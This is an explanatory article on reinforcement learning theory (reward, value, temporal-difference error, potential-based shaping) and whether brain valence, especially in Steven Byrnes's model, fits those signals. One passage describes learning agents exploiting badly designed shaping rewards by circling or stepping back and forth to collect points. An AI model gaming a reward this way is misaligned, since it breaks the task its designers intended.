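# Reward, value and valence in the brain: whether brains have the signals that reinforcement learning describes

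## What do reward, value and valence mean?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn what to do from rewards and penalties, without being shown the right action. Computer scientists use it to build machines that learn by trial and error, and they took many of its core ideas from experiments on animals. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have used the theory to explain how brains learn what is worth pursuing. In the theory, *reward* is a number the system receives for what has just happened, and *value* is the system's own learned estimate of how much reward is still to come. Psychologists and neuroscientists also speak of *valence*, which is roughly how good or bad something seems to a person or an animal. It is an open question whether valence in the brain is like reward, value, or neither.

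### Reward and value

Most researchers take their vocabulary from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, which is whatever information it has about how things stand, such as where a rat is in a maze or how hungry it is. The agent takes an *action*. One step later, it receives a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero, and enters a new state. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be a simple lookup table or a laborious search through possible futures, and it may involve chance.

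The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, which often means passing up the largest reward on offer now. The total from some moment onwards is the *return*, G. For an agent that never stops, a plain sum could be infinite, so theorists usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 on the second step, and about 0.35 on the eleventh. With γ = 0, only the reward on the next step counts.

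The *value function*, V(s), is the agent's learned estimate of the return to expect from state s if it keeps following its current policy. The true value is the average return that would actually follow, which the agent does not know and can only approach through experience. A related function, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s.

Reward and value can differ even in a very small world. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent that moves at random over a grid of 25 squares, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, and loses a point each time it bumps into the edge. Any move from square A earns 10 points but takes the agent to a square where it is likely to hit the edge, so the value of A is 8.8, less than the reward there. Any move from square B earns 5 points and takes the agent somewhere safer, so the value of B is 5.3, more than the reward there.

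In the book's *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward. But an agent should base its choices on values, heading for the state with the highest value even if the reward along the way is low.

A reward can be given and still come from inside the body. An animal's nervous system presumably computes its own rewards, for example from the taste of sugar or from damage to the skin. Sutton and Barto still count that computation as part of the environment, because it defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. Drawn this way, the boundary between agent and environment runs inside the skull, around the part that learns. A given reward can also vary with the state, which can include the body's *internal state*, h for short, meaning its hunger, thirst or salt level. The same mouthful could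 then bring a large reward to a hungry animal and a small one to a full animal, with no learning in between.

### Learning from errors

An agent cannot look up the return, because most of it lies in the future. It can, however, compare its estimate with what it finds one step later. The *reward prediction error*, δ (delta), measures the gap:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state that the agent has just left, r is the reward it received on the way, and s′ is the new state. The sum r + γV(s′) is a fresh estimate of the return from s, better informed by one step of experience, and V(s) is the old estimate. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one:

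V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate, α (alpha), lies between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the move. This procedure is called *temporal-difference learning*. Kishida and Sands, in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, give the same two formulas but use a different convention for value. They include the present reward in the present state's value, while Sutton and Barto include only the rewards that follow.

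Suppose a flash of light (the cue) always comes just before a drop of juice, which brings a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and let the cue's value start at 0. No further reward follows the juice, so V(s′) is 0 and the error at the juice is 1 minus the cue's current value.

| Pairing | Value of the cue beforehand | Reward from the juice | Error at the juice | Value of the cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
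| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The juice brings a reward of exactly 1 at every pairing, but by the tenth the error at the juice has fallen to about 0.002 because the juice is hardly a surprise anymore. Someone who could measure only the error would see the response to the juice fade almost to nothing, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the juice had lost its worth.

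The error has moved to the cue. If the flash comes without warning, the state before it has a value near 0, so the flash produces an error of about 0.5 on the second pairing and 0.75 on the third (with γ close to 1). If the experimenter withholds the juice after three pairings, the error when the juice was due is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. Recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys show a similar pattern, which is a large part of why neuroscientists took up the theory.

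In the error formula, the term γV(s′) is itself an estimate, so the agent is partly correcting one estimate with another. Only the reward r comes from outside the estimates. If r were zero everywhere and γ were less than 1, the only values consistent with the formula would be zero for every state. Reward is therefore a *ground-truth signal*, which is a signal that corrects a learned estimate and is not produced by that estimate.

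### Actors, critics and planners

The agent described so far only predicts, but to act well it must also improve its policy. One common design gives that job to a separate component. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic learns the value function, the actor learns the policy, and the same prediction error trains both. A positive δ means that the last action turned out better than the critic had estimated. The actor's learning rule then makes that action more likely in that situation, or less likely if δ is negative. The critic's rule adjusts V so that later errors are closer to zero.

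In Sutton and Barto's version, the actor receives δ and has no direct access to the reward. They therefore distinguish the reward signal from the *reinforcement signal*, which is whatever directs the changes that a learning rule makes. In everyday speech and a fair amount of older neuroscience, "reward" covers both.

A basic actor-critic system like this is *model-free*. It stores values, or a policy, and acts on what it has stored. A *model-based* system keeps a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict the outcome of each action, and works out values from those predictions. Sutton and Barto explain the difference with an imaginary rat in a maze, where two turns take it to one of four boxes. Left and then right leads to a reward of 4, left twice to nothing, right and then left to 2, and right twice to 3. After many runs, a model-free rat has stored a value of 4 for turning left at the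 start and 3 for turning right, so it goes left. It doesn't need to know what is in each box. A model-based rat knows which turns lead to which box and what each box holds, and it finds the best route by comparing the outcomes it predicts.

Both rats take the same path until something changes. Suppose the experimenter puts each rat straight into the best box, where it now finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. The model-based rat updates its record of that box, and on its next run it turns right twice and collects 3. The model-free rat still goes left, because its stored value for that turn is out of date and will fall only after more runs through the maze, possibly many. Psychologists make much the same distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour, and an animal can have both.

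Reward and value remain distinct in planning, because a planner must know how rewarding each outcome is before it can compute the value of a route. But planning complicates the search for value in the brain, because a planner's preferences can change immediately, without slow retraining of a stored V. A sudden change in what an animal wants therefore does not show that the animal lacks a value function.

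### The senses of "valence"

"Valence" has no definition as firm as these. Kishida and Sands describe emotional valence as subjective value, and many writers use the word in roughly that sense. Others give it various narrower meanings.

Some writers use valence to mean motivational pull. Steven Byrnes, in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, proposes that the brain has a signal that, when positive, keeps the current thought in mind, where it may turn into action, and, when negative, makes the brain drop the thought and look for another. He assigns valence to thoughts, not activities, so going to the gym has no valence of its own. Thinking of a visit as keeping a New Year's resolution may be attractive, while thinking of the same visit as time in a loud, cold, smelly room may be repellent. Valence in this sense is close to what psychologists call *wanting*, or incentive salience, which is the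 pull of a thing or of a cue for it.

Another meaning is felt pleasantness, usually called *liking* or hedonic tone. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is cold and climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater. The thought of fetching it has positive motivational valence, since otherwise the person wouldn't go, but the climb itself isn't pleasant. Experiments suggest that wanting and liking also depend on partly different brain processes.

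Researchers also speak of the valence of a stimulus, calling a sweet taste positive and an electric shock negative. This shorthand is convenient but slightly misleading, because it treats valence as a property of the stimulus, when valence depends on who encounters it and what state they are in. Byrnes notes that the word "religion" has different valences for different people.

Finally, moods have valence. A mood can last for hours or weeks and need not be about anything in particular. Byrnes connects mood with motivational pull by hypothesizing that lowering the valence of every thought would produce something much like depression, and raising it would produce something much like mania.

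These uses all concern how good or bad something seems to the brain. But they differ enough that "valence is a learned value" could be true of motivational pull and false of felt pleasantness, or true of a food and make little sense for a mood.

### Where to look in the brain

*Dopamine neurons* have their cell bodies mainly in two clusters in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. Each neuron releases the chemical dopamine at roughly 500,000 contacts, by Sutton and Barto's figure. The *striatum* is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the forebrain. It receives signals from nearly all of the cortex and from dopamine neurons. The *hypothalamus*, a small region at the base of the brain, works with the brainstem to track bodily variables such as salt level and blood pressure. The *orbitofrontal cortex* lies just above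 the eyes, and its activity varies with how much a person or a monkey values a stimulus and with the reward expected from an action.

Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv proposed mapping the actor-critic design onto this anatomy. The ventral (lower) part of the striatum would contain the value-learning part of the critic, the dorsal (upper) part would contain the actor, and dopamine would carry δ to both. Sutton and Barto find this mapping suggestive but too simple as it stands. In rats, for instance, inactivating one part of the dorsal striatum impairs habits, while inactivating a neighbouring part impairs goal-directed behaviour, so the dorsal striatum cannot be just a model-free actor.

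The reward term is harder to match to a brain signal than the error term. Sutton and Barto think it unlikely that any brain contains a single master signal like the r in the equations. They treat r as an abstraction for the combined effect of many systems that each assess how good or bad some sensation or state is. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) describes a songbird experiment by Murdoch and colleagues that supports this view. Strobe flashes taught the birds to avoid a place but had no such effect on their song, while bursts of noise changed their song but not their preference for a place. A single punishment signal that fed all learning equally would not produce this result.

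Several reward signals would not be much of a problem for the theory, since each could train its own values. A signal that acts as both reward and value would be harder to fit. Byrnes thinks that motivational valence is such a signal. It resembles a reward when inborn circuits set it directly, as in pain or in eating when hungry, and it resembles a value when the thought of walking to get candy appeals because of the candy at the end. Even if different signals carry the two roles, they are difficult to separate by experiment, because activity related to reward appears in nearly every part of the brain and, as Sutton and Barto warn, the different signals tend to rise and fall together.

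In reinforcement learning, the system receives reward and uses it to correct the values it has learned. Does the brain contain reward and value signals that are related in this way?

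## What are the competing accounts of valence in the brain?

There are two broad accounts. The *learned-estimate account* holds that valence is wholly or mostly a learned value estimate that a separate reward signal trains. The *context-only account* holds that the brain has no separate reward and value signals, only evaluations that shift with the body's state, current goals and the available alternatives.

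Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain learns, gave the most explicit version of the learned-estimate account in a series of blog posts in December 2023. He was still clarifying parts of it in 2026. The account is about motivational valence, and it treats felt pleasantness as a separate signal that helps determine it. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* limits the claim to the brain's main reinforcement learning system, which evaluates whether something is a good idea for the animal overall. Narrower systems may have their own rewards. For example, a system that controls muscles might receive reward for smooth, efficient movement.

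### Byrnes's circuit

The circuit contains a learned guess, an innate signal and a mixture of the two.

In Byrnes's account, the *valence guess* comes from a predictor in the striatum that learns from experience. This predictor is his version of the value function. It takes in the *context*, meaning everything the person is currently thinking and perceiving, and outputs a single number.

The *hedonic signal* comes from innately wired circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits receive direct information about the body, so water on the tongue when a person is thirsty produces a strongly positive signal. Byrnes identifies this signal with liking, and thinks "pleasure" and "relief" are mostly words for the same signal in different situations.

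The *actual valence* is a weighted average of the hedonic signal and the guess. Byrnes presents the circuit as a diagram, but it amounts to this formula:

actual valence = w × hedonic signal + (1 − w) × valence guess

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the innate circuits adjust it from moment to moment. Byrnes regards the average as a simplification. The brain might add the two signals, as most textbook algorithms would, or combine them in some more complicated way.

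Actual valence determines whether the current thought is kept or discarded, and it also trains the predictor. A fraction of a second after each prediction, the predictor receives the actual valence as the correct value. Learning then raises the prediction for that context if it was too low and lowers it if it was too high. These processes run continuously and in parallel.

Byrnes argues that a brain reduces everything to one number because an animal must trade off things that have little in common. For example, whether a worm digs into the seabed or swims affects its energy reserves, salt balance, risk of injury and chance of finding a mate. He thinks the only practical way to make such choices with any foresight is to put all these effects on a common scale. He also guesses that the signal representing this number is very old, and descends from one that made small worm-like animals, some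 600 million years ago, keep going in the same direction when things were going well and pick a new direction at random when they were not.

### The two extremes

The circuit is easiest to understand when w is 1 or 0.

When w is 1, which Byrnes calls override mode, the hedonic signal alone sets the actual valence. Suppose that during a massage the hedonic signal is +5 and the valence guess is +1. Actual valence is +5, so the predictor's guess for that context moves from +1 towards +5. This is *supervised learning*, in which a learner adjusts its answers to match correct answers that come from elsewhere. The thought of booking a massage shares many features with having one, so next week the predictor will give that thought a positive guess too, and the person may feel like going.

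When w is 0, the guess passes straight through and becomes the actual valence. Byrnes calls this defer-to-predictor mode. His example is someone working on a maths problem in their head. The hypothalamus and brainstem have almost no information about whether a step in the algebra is a good one, so they have nothing to correct the guess with. The predictor then learns from its own later output. If the person moves from thought X to thought Y, learning shifts the guess for X towards the guess for Y. The error is

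δ = V(Y) − V(X)

This is the temporal-difference error from the previous section with the reward set to zero and no discounting (γ = 1). If X is "try squaring both sides" and Y is "now the awkward term cancels", X gains value because it led to Y, even though nothing pleasant has happened to the body.

If the thought doesn't change, then V(Y) and V(X) are the same, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing, however wrong its guess is. Byrnes assumes that fear has a predictor of the same type, and illustrates the point with a story the psychiatrist David Burns tells about his own fear of heights. As a schoolboy, Burns stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about a quarter of an hour. Then the fear suddenly disappeared, and afterwards he loved working on ladders. On Byrnes's reading, the predicted fear sustained itself while the situation stayed the same, until innate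 circuits forced the body back to calm and so produced an error from which the predictor could learn. The story fits the circuit well, though psychologists have other explanations of why exposure reduces fear.

The guesses are therefore tied to the body only when the hedonic signal has some weight. Over time, each guess comes to predict what the hedonic signal will be when it next takes over, even if that is much later.

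This differs from the textbook value function, which estimates the sum of all future rewards. Suppose a stubbed toe produces a signal of −1 for as long as it hurts. With no discounting, the textbook value of stubbing it is −20 if the pain lasts 20 seconds and −40 if it lasts 40 seconds. In Byrnes's circuit, the guess is −1 in both cases. He prefers this result because he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. But he doesn't consider the example decisive, since a textbook system could produce the same result with a more complicated reward.

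Temporal-difference learning also has a well-known difficulty with distant outcomes, because value may have to travel back one time step per attempt. If each step lasts 0.3 seconds, a holiday a month away is nearly ten million steps off, yet people learn to plan holidays with far fewer attempts. Byrnes proposes that the context contains ideas that last. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite. If the bite raises the value guessed for that idea, it also raises the value guessed for the bus ride, so one lunch may be enough.

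### Fetching a sweater

The circuit explains how the cold person in Byrnes's example can climb the stairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb. Suppose that the valence guess is +3, because sweaters have been warm and comfortable in the past, and that the hedonic signal is −1, because the person is cold and the stairs are a nuisance. With equal weights, the actual valence is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = +1

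It is positive, so the thought of fetching the sweater stays in mind and the person keeps climbing. The hedonic signal is negative, so the climb feels mildly unpleasant. This is wanting without liking. The outcome depends on the weights:

| Weight on the hedonic signal (w) | Actual valence | Error in the guess if the thought stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −3 |
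| 1 | −1 | −4 |

Above a weight of 0.75, valence is negative and the person turns back.

The last column shows that, with equal weights, the actual valence is 2 lower than the guess, so each moment on the stairs slightly lowers the predictor's guess for the thought of fetching a sweater. On an endless staircase, the guess would fall towards −1, and the person would give up when it reached +1, where it and the hedonic signal would cancel out. A real climb takes perhaps 30 seconds, and Byrnes expects the guess to dominate throughout because the brainstem has little evidence about whether the trip is worthwhile. When the person puts on the sweater, the hedonic signal jumps to, say, +4 and becomes dominant, and the guess rises from +3 towards +4.

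The same arithmetic explains how a person can enjoy a massage without wanting to do anything. A steady positive hedonic signal keeps the valence of the thought "I'm relaxing" positive for as long as the massage lasts, so the thought continues. A fond memory of a massage doesn't come with that steady signal, and Byrnes expects it to become less motivating if the person dwells on it for too long.

### Reward, value or both?

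In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes calls valence a "funny mixture" of value function and reward function. In the circuit, the mixture depends on w, so actual valence behaves like a reward when w is near 1 and like a value when w is near 0. The valence guess is always a learned estimate, and the hedonic signal is the closest thing in the circuit to a reward. Byrnes therefore mostly accepts the learned-estimate account for motivational valence, but not for felt pleasantness, which he groups with reward. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan disagrees about pleasantness because he regards liking as an early estimate of value.

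Byrnes also separates the valence that a thought has from the valence that a person imagines. The cortex receives a copy of the valence signal, much as it receives signals from the eyes, and learns to predict it. Someone can therefore imagine being thrilled by a job offer while the thought has little actual valence. He compares this to someone who says "I would be so incredibly angry" while their heart rate rises only slightly. Only the actual valence determines whether a thought is kept or discarded. The imagined valence is part of the thought's content and, like any other content, can influence the actual valence.

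When Byrnes published the appendix that describes the hedonic signal, he said that he had put much less thought into it than into the rest of the series, and gave about a 30% chance that he would think it wrong in some important way in a year or two. He had worked through the general type of circuit in his head but had not simulated it. Much of the proposal's support comes from everyday experience, which it was partly designed to fit, so that support is weaker than it looks. In the comments on *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, a reader who had spent a research career on dopamine and higher cognition thought that the idea agreed with a vast amount of experimental work, but that the evidence was not enough to establish that dopamine signals valence. The proposal is valuable mainly because it specifies the parts, which parts train which, and roughly where in the brain to look.

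### The problem of abstract pleasures

One commenter asked how an innate circuit for the hedonic signal could recognise everything people take pleasure in, such as an email from a close friend or finishing a research project. Genes cannot contain a description of either, and if much of the brain learns from scratch, the patterns of activity that represent "friend" or "project" will differ from one person to the next. The commenter accepted that a learned circuit might come to respond to such things, but then pleasure would also be a learned estimate, and the brain would lose its independent source of correction.

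Byrnes replied that the circuits are innate but that many of their inputs are learned. He thinks the brain has dozens to hundreds of predictors besides the one for valence, each of which learns to predict a particular bodily reaction, such as disgust, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Each has its own innate signal to correct it. The innate circuits that produce the hedonic signal receive these predictions and can combine them with a simple inborn rule. The rule only has to respond to the pattern of predictions that the email has come to trigger, so it doesn't need to recognise the email itself.

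His most detailed example is laughter. He thinks innate circuits trigger laughter when signs of bodily arousal and signs of calm occur in a certain combination, and that laughter is pleasant. Since a memory can set off the same signs, someone lying alone in bed can remember an old joke, laugh and enjoy it. He suggests that the thought of being liked or admired is innately rewarding in a similar way, which would explain the friend's email. For the finished project, he appeals to an innate drive to satisfy curiosity, and points out that computer scientists have built learning agents whose reward depends on changes in their own predictions as well as on outside events.

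In April 2026, he added a clarification to the appendix, accepting that his phrase "genetically-hardwired circuitry" may have misled people into thinking that all the inputs were innate too.

The reply shows that innate circuits could respond to abstract things, but not yet how. Byrnes says he doesn't know the exact mechanism of most human social instincts. He also insists that any proposed drive must be one that genes could wire up, which he thinks rules out many attractive ideas. The commenter's doubt remains reasonable until someone traces a complete path from the email to the pleasure.

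The reply also means that the hedonic signal no longer simply measures the state of the body, because it changes as a person learns. It can still count as a ground-truth reward signal, as long as it draws on predictors of goosebumps or cortisol and not on the valence guess itself. But pleasure in a friend's emails could grow over the years exactly as a learned value would, which makes the hedonic signal and learned value much harder for an outside observer to tell apart.

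### Two forms of the context-only account

People who emphasise context can mean two quite different things.

The weak form of the context-only account accepts that the brain has reward signals and value signals, and adds that both depend on bodily state, goals and alternatives. Many neuroscientists hold a similar view. In a review of how the brain processes valence, Tye describes the function of the circuits involved as dynamic and context-dependent. Tye's list of the causes of change includes both the body's needs and synaptic plasticity, the changes in connections between neurons that underlie learning, so the function of these circuits can evidently depend on both context and learning.

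In its strong form, the account says that the brain has no separable reward or value, only preferences that it makes afresh for each choice. Suppose a hungry traveller with a train to catch can buy a sandwich or a bowl of soup. Her brain takes account of her hunger, the time and what she knows about each food, and produces a preference for the sandwich. The next day she is cold and in no hurry, and it produces a preference for the soup. According to the strong form, her brain never stored a value for either food, and no signal after the meal updated a stored value based on how good the food was.

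A reader of *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* suggested to Byrnes, without endorsing the idea, that valence might be only an abstraction over the competition between thoughts, as evolutionary fitness is an abstraction over survival and reproduction. "This thought had positive valence" might then mean only that the thought won. The reader also suggested that valence might be real but spread widely over many brain systems. Byrnes rejected both suggestions. He thinks that in very simple animals valence is literally the combined firing of a population of dopamine neurons, and that this is still nearly true in mammals, with many caveats. He said his view is much closer to valence being encoded "by spikes going down specific known axons".

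The strong form has few explicit defenders, and the researchers who come closest each accept only part of it. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that the brain may not compute or store economic values at all, but they leave room for reward to shape behaviour directly. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield doubt that the outside world supplies reward ready-made, but they propose that the brain generates its own by comparing its present state with its goals. Someone could combine the two arguments to reject both reward and value, but neither pair does so.

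### Where the accounts conflict

The weak form and the learned-estimate account are compatible, as a small change to the error formula makes clear. If reward and value can depend on internal state, h, as well as on the outside situation, s, the formula becomes

δ = r(s, h) + γV(s′, h′) − V(s, h)

Suppose that soup brings a reward of 4 when a person is hungry and 0.5 when they are full, and that a bell always rings just before the soup arrives. After enough meals in both states, with γ close to 1 and no reward after the soup, the learned value of the bell is about 4 when the person is hungry and 0.5 when they are full. The person's response to the bell changes with bodily state from one hour to the next, even though every value is an estimate learned from a separate reward. Goals and alternatives can also be part of the state, so learned values can depend on them in the same way.

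Byrnes's circuit depends on context in three places. The predictor takes the whole context as its input, the hedonic signal responds to needs such as thirst, and the innate circuits change how much weight each of the two gets. Byrnes says that a person can like golf when thinking about it in one way and dislike it in another mood. Showing that an evaluation changes with hunger, mood or the other available options is therefore not evidence against his account.

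If a theorist may add anything to the state after seeing the results, the learned-estimate account can absorb any effect of context and predicts very little. It makes firmer predictions about the effects of experience. A predictor trained on the bell only when the animal was full has had no chance to learn what the bell is worth when the animal is hungry, so it must generalise from what it has learned. If an animal gets the new value right the first time, some other explanation is needed. Byrnes looks for one in a 2024 post, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which discusses rats that suddenly need salt.

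The real dispute is therefore with the strong form, and it is about learning. The strong form allows the traveller to learn that sandwiches are filling and that soup is slow to arrive, and ordinary surprises, such as a tiny sandwich, can correct those beliefs without any reward. But the beliefs don't give her brain a reason to favour being full over being hungry. A defender might answer that the brain compares her present hunger with a preferred level and acts to close the gap. If closing the gap also changes how strongly the sandwich attracts her next time, the comparison functions as a reward, and the strong form has become the weak one. If the comparison guides only the present choice and leaves nothing behind except beliefs about sandwiches, her brain has no reward signal in the sense that reinforcement learning requires.

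## What observations would tell the accounts apart?

An animal's choices depend on the rewards it has received, the estimates it has learned and its rule for acting on those estimates. Watching what it chooses is the simplest way to find out what it finds rewarding, but quite different combinations of these three things can lead to the same choice. For one class of rewards, computer scientists have proved exactly what an observer can infer from choices.

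### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Engineers often give a learning agent extra rewards to speed up its progress, but this practice, called *shaping*, can easily backfire. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains the fault with a simpler task, in which the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, the agent gains 2 points by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back. It can therefore repeat the two steps and collect points for ever without reaching the goal.

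Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) (phi), called its potential, and replaces the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now gains a bonus when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses the same amount when it returns. In the bicycle example, the agent loses an extra 3 points for a step back, so a step forward and a step back together lose it 2 points, the same as without the bonus. Ng and his colleagues proved that this method, called *potential-based shaping*, leaves the best policy unchanged.

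To see why, suppose that the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra terms add this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials have some upper and lower limit, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). That amount depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. (With γ = 1, the argument still works if every run ends in a state whose potential is zero.)

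Ng and his colleagues also showed that no other added reward provides this guarantee in every possible environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this remains true even if the guarantee only has to hold in a much smaller set of environments.

### An innate reward or an innate guess?

Evolution could make an animal seek out red berries in two ways. It could make the sight of them rewarding, or it could give the animal an innately high estimate of the reward that will follow when berries are in view. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the two are equivalent if the innate reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the innate estimate is Φ(s).

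The proof compares the prediction errors of two learners. One receives the shaping reward, so its error is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The other receives no shaping reward, but each of its estimates starts out higher by Φ. Its error is

δ = r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same expression. Equal errors produce equal changes, so the two sets of estimates always differ by exactly Φ. Wiewiora's own version concerns learners that store a value for each action in each state. The gap of Φ(s) is the same for every action available in a state, so it doesn't affect the choices of any learner that chooses by comparing those actions' values. Nearly all the standard choice rules work this way.

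Suppose the potential is 1 when berries are in view and 0 otherwise, γ is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The berries are hollow, so eating them brings no reward of its own.

| Event | Shaping reward (innate-reward animal only) | Value of berries in view beforehand, innate-reward animal | Value of berries in view beforehand, innate-estimate animal | Error in both animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sight | +1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
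| First bite | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second sight | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second bite | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both animals are excited by the first berries, disappointed by the first bite, and less disappointed by the second. Neither their choices nor their prediction errors, which match at every step, could show which animal is which. An experimenter would have to measure the stored value or the incoming reward separately. This problem matters particularly for pleasure, because *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) treats liking as a shaping term of this kind.

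The equivalence requires the two learners to go through the same sequence of experiences, which *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict. This requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because the learners start with the same probabilities of choosing each action and their probabilities still match after any history they share, so every possible sequence is equally likely for both.

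The proof also relies on assumptions that are more doubtful for a brain: each state has its own entry in a table, and the entries change only through prediction errors. If an animal also forgets, its innate estimate will fade with disuse, while an innate reward will be just as strong the next time the berries appear.

The result also covers only rewards that are later cancelled by an equal loss. An animal that gained a point from every sight of the berries, and never lost it, would keep returning to look at hollow ones, whereas an animal with only an innate estimate of their value would eventually stop. Behaviour can therefore distinguish an innate estimate from a plain innate reward, but not from an innate reward that is later cancelled.

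### A reward for every occasion

The opposite danger is that a theorist can explain everything. Reward may reasonably depend on the outside situation, s, and on internal state, h. A theorist may want to add context, c, which covers goals, alternatives and recent events, and write reward as r(s, h, c). If nothing limits what c can include, some reward function will fit any behaviour.

Suppose someone chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over an orange, and an orange over an apple. No fixed set of values can produce this pattern, because the apple would have to be worth more than itself. But if a fruit's value can depend on what lies beside it, a theorist can give each fruit a value of 1 next to the fruit it beats and 0 next to the fruit that beats it. The theorist can fit anything an animal does in the same way, by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the animal did in that exact context and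 0 to everything else. The resulting reward function fits the behavior perfectly, but it only lists what the animal did.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv raise this worry about value in general. They ask whether anyone can determine the value of an apple at all if it is worth one amount after an orange and another without it. If a theory lets value depend on any recent event, value explains nothing that the events and choices don't already explain.

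The remedy is to decide in advance what reward may depend on, estimate one reward function from some tasks, and use it, unchanged, to predict behaviour in others. A researcher might estimate how much a rat values food and water when it is very hungry and when it is full, then predict its choices in a new maze when it is moderately hungry. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that earlier researchers had narrowed the range of possible rewards by combining behaviour from several tasks. But testing in new mazes alone won't reveal a shaping term, because the term leaves the best policy unchanged in all of them. To detect it, researchers must also intervene in the brain or record from it.

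### Five tests

The table gives the predictions of the learned-estimate account and the strong context-only account, according to which the brain has no separable reward or value. The weak context-only account generally agrees with the learned-estimate account.

| Test | Learned-estimate account | Strong context-only account |
|---|---|---|
| After a change in bodily state, does the response to a cue lag behind the response to the outcome, until the animal experiences the outcome again? | Yes, if the animal has never had the outcome in the new state | No, if the animal knows what the outcome does for its body |
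| Does a value learned in one bodily state persist in another? | Yes, until new experience corrects it | No, the preference changes with the state |
| What happens when an experimenter drives the signal artificially? | Driving the reward trains later choices. Driving the estimate moves present behaviour, and the effect then fades | Driving any evaluation moves present behaviour and leaves nothing behind except beliefs |
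| With bodily state fixed, does any outcome signal stay the same when the alternatives change? | Yes, the reward signal | No |
| Can a learner with a policy but no stored values explain the same data? | No, some data should require stored values | Yes, and a learner without reward should manage too |

The lag test relies on a difference in speed. A reward that depends on internal state can change as soon as the body does, while a stored value changes only after a prediction error. But an animal might also lag because it doesn't know that sugar water relieves thirst, which would be compatible with the strong context-only account.

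The absence of a lag is not decisive either. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes explains how a cue's pull could change at once through the bodily predictors that feed the innate circuits in his model. The cue triggers the same prediction of salt as before, but the innate response to that prediction switches from aversion to attraction when the body needs salt. Byrnes thinks such predictions fade quickly when the outcome is some seconds or several actions away. If so, responses to a lever at the far end of a cage should lag more than responses to a light that comes just before the food. He based this idea partly on existing results, so testing it requires new experiments that vary the delay.

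To test whether values persist, an experimenter could teach a bird that a red key brings a seed when it is hungry and that a blue key brings the same seed when it is nearly full. Later, the bird chooses between the keys in a single bodily state. The seed and the bird's present need are the same for both keys, so a preference for red must come from its earlier experience with them. That preference could still be a habit of pecking red, which is a stored policy rather than a stored value.

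Artificial stimulation can reveal more than choices alone. If stimulation adds an amount b(s) to the value estimate in certain states, it adds γb(s′) − b(s) to the error, because the estimate appears twice in the error formula. This is a shaping term. It may sway the animal at first, and may even train the actions that lead up to the stimulation, but by the shaping theorem it has no effect in the long run, because the amount added when the animal enters a state is offset by the amount subtracted when it leaves. An artificial reward has no such offset, so it can permanently change what the animal learns to do.

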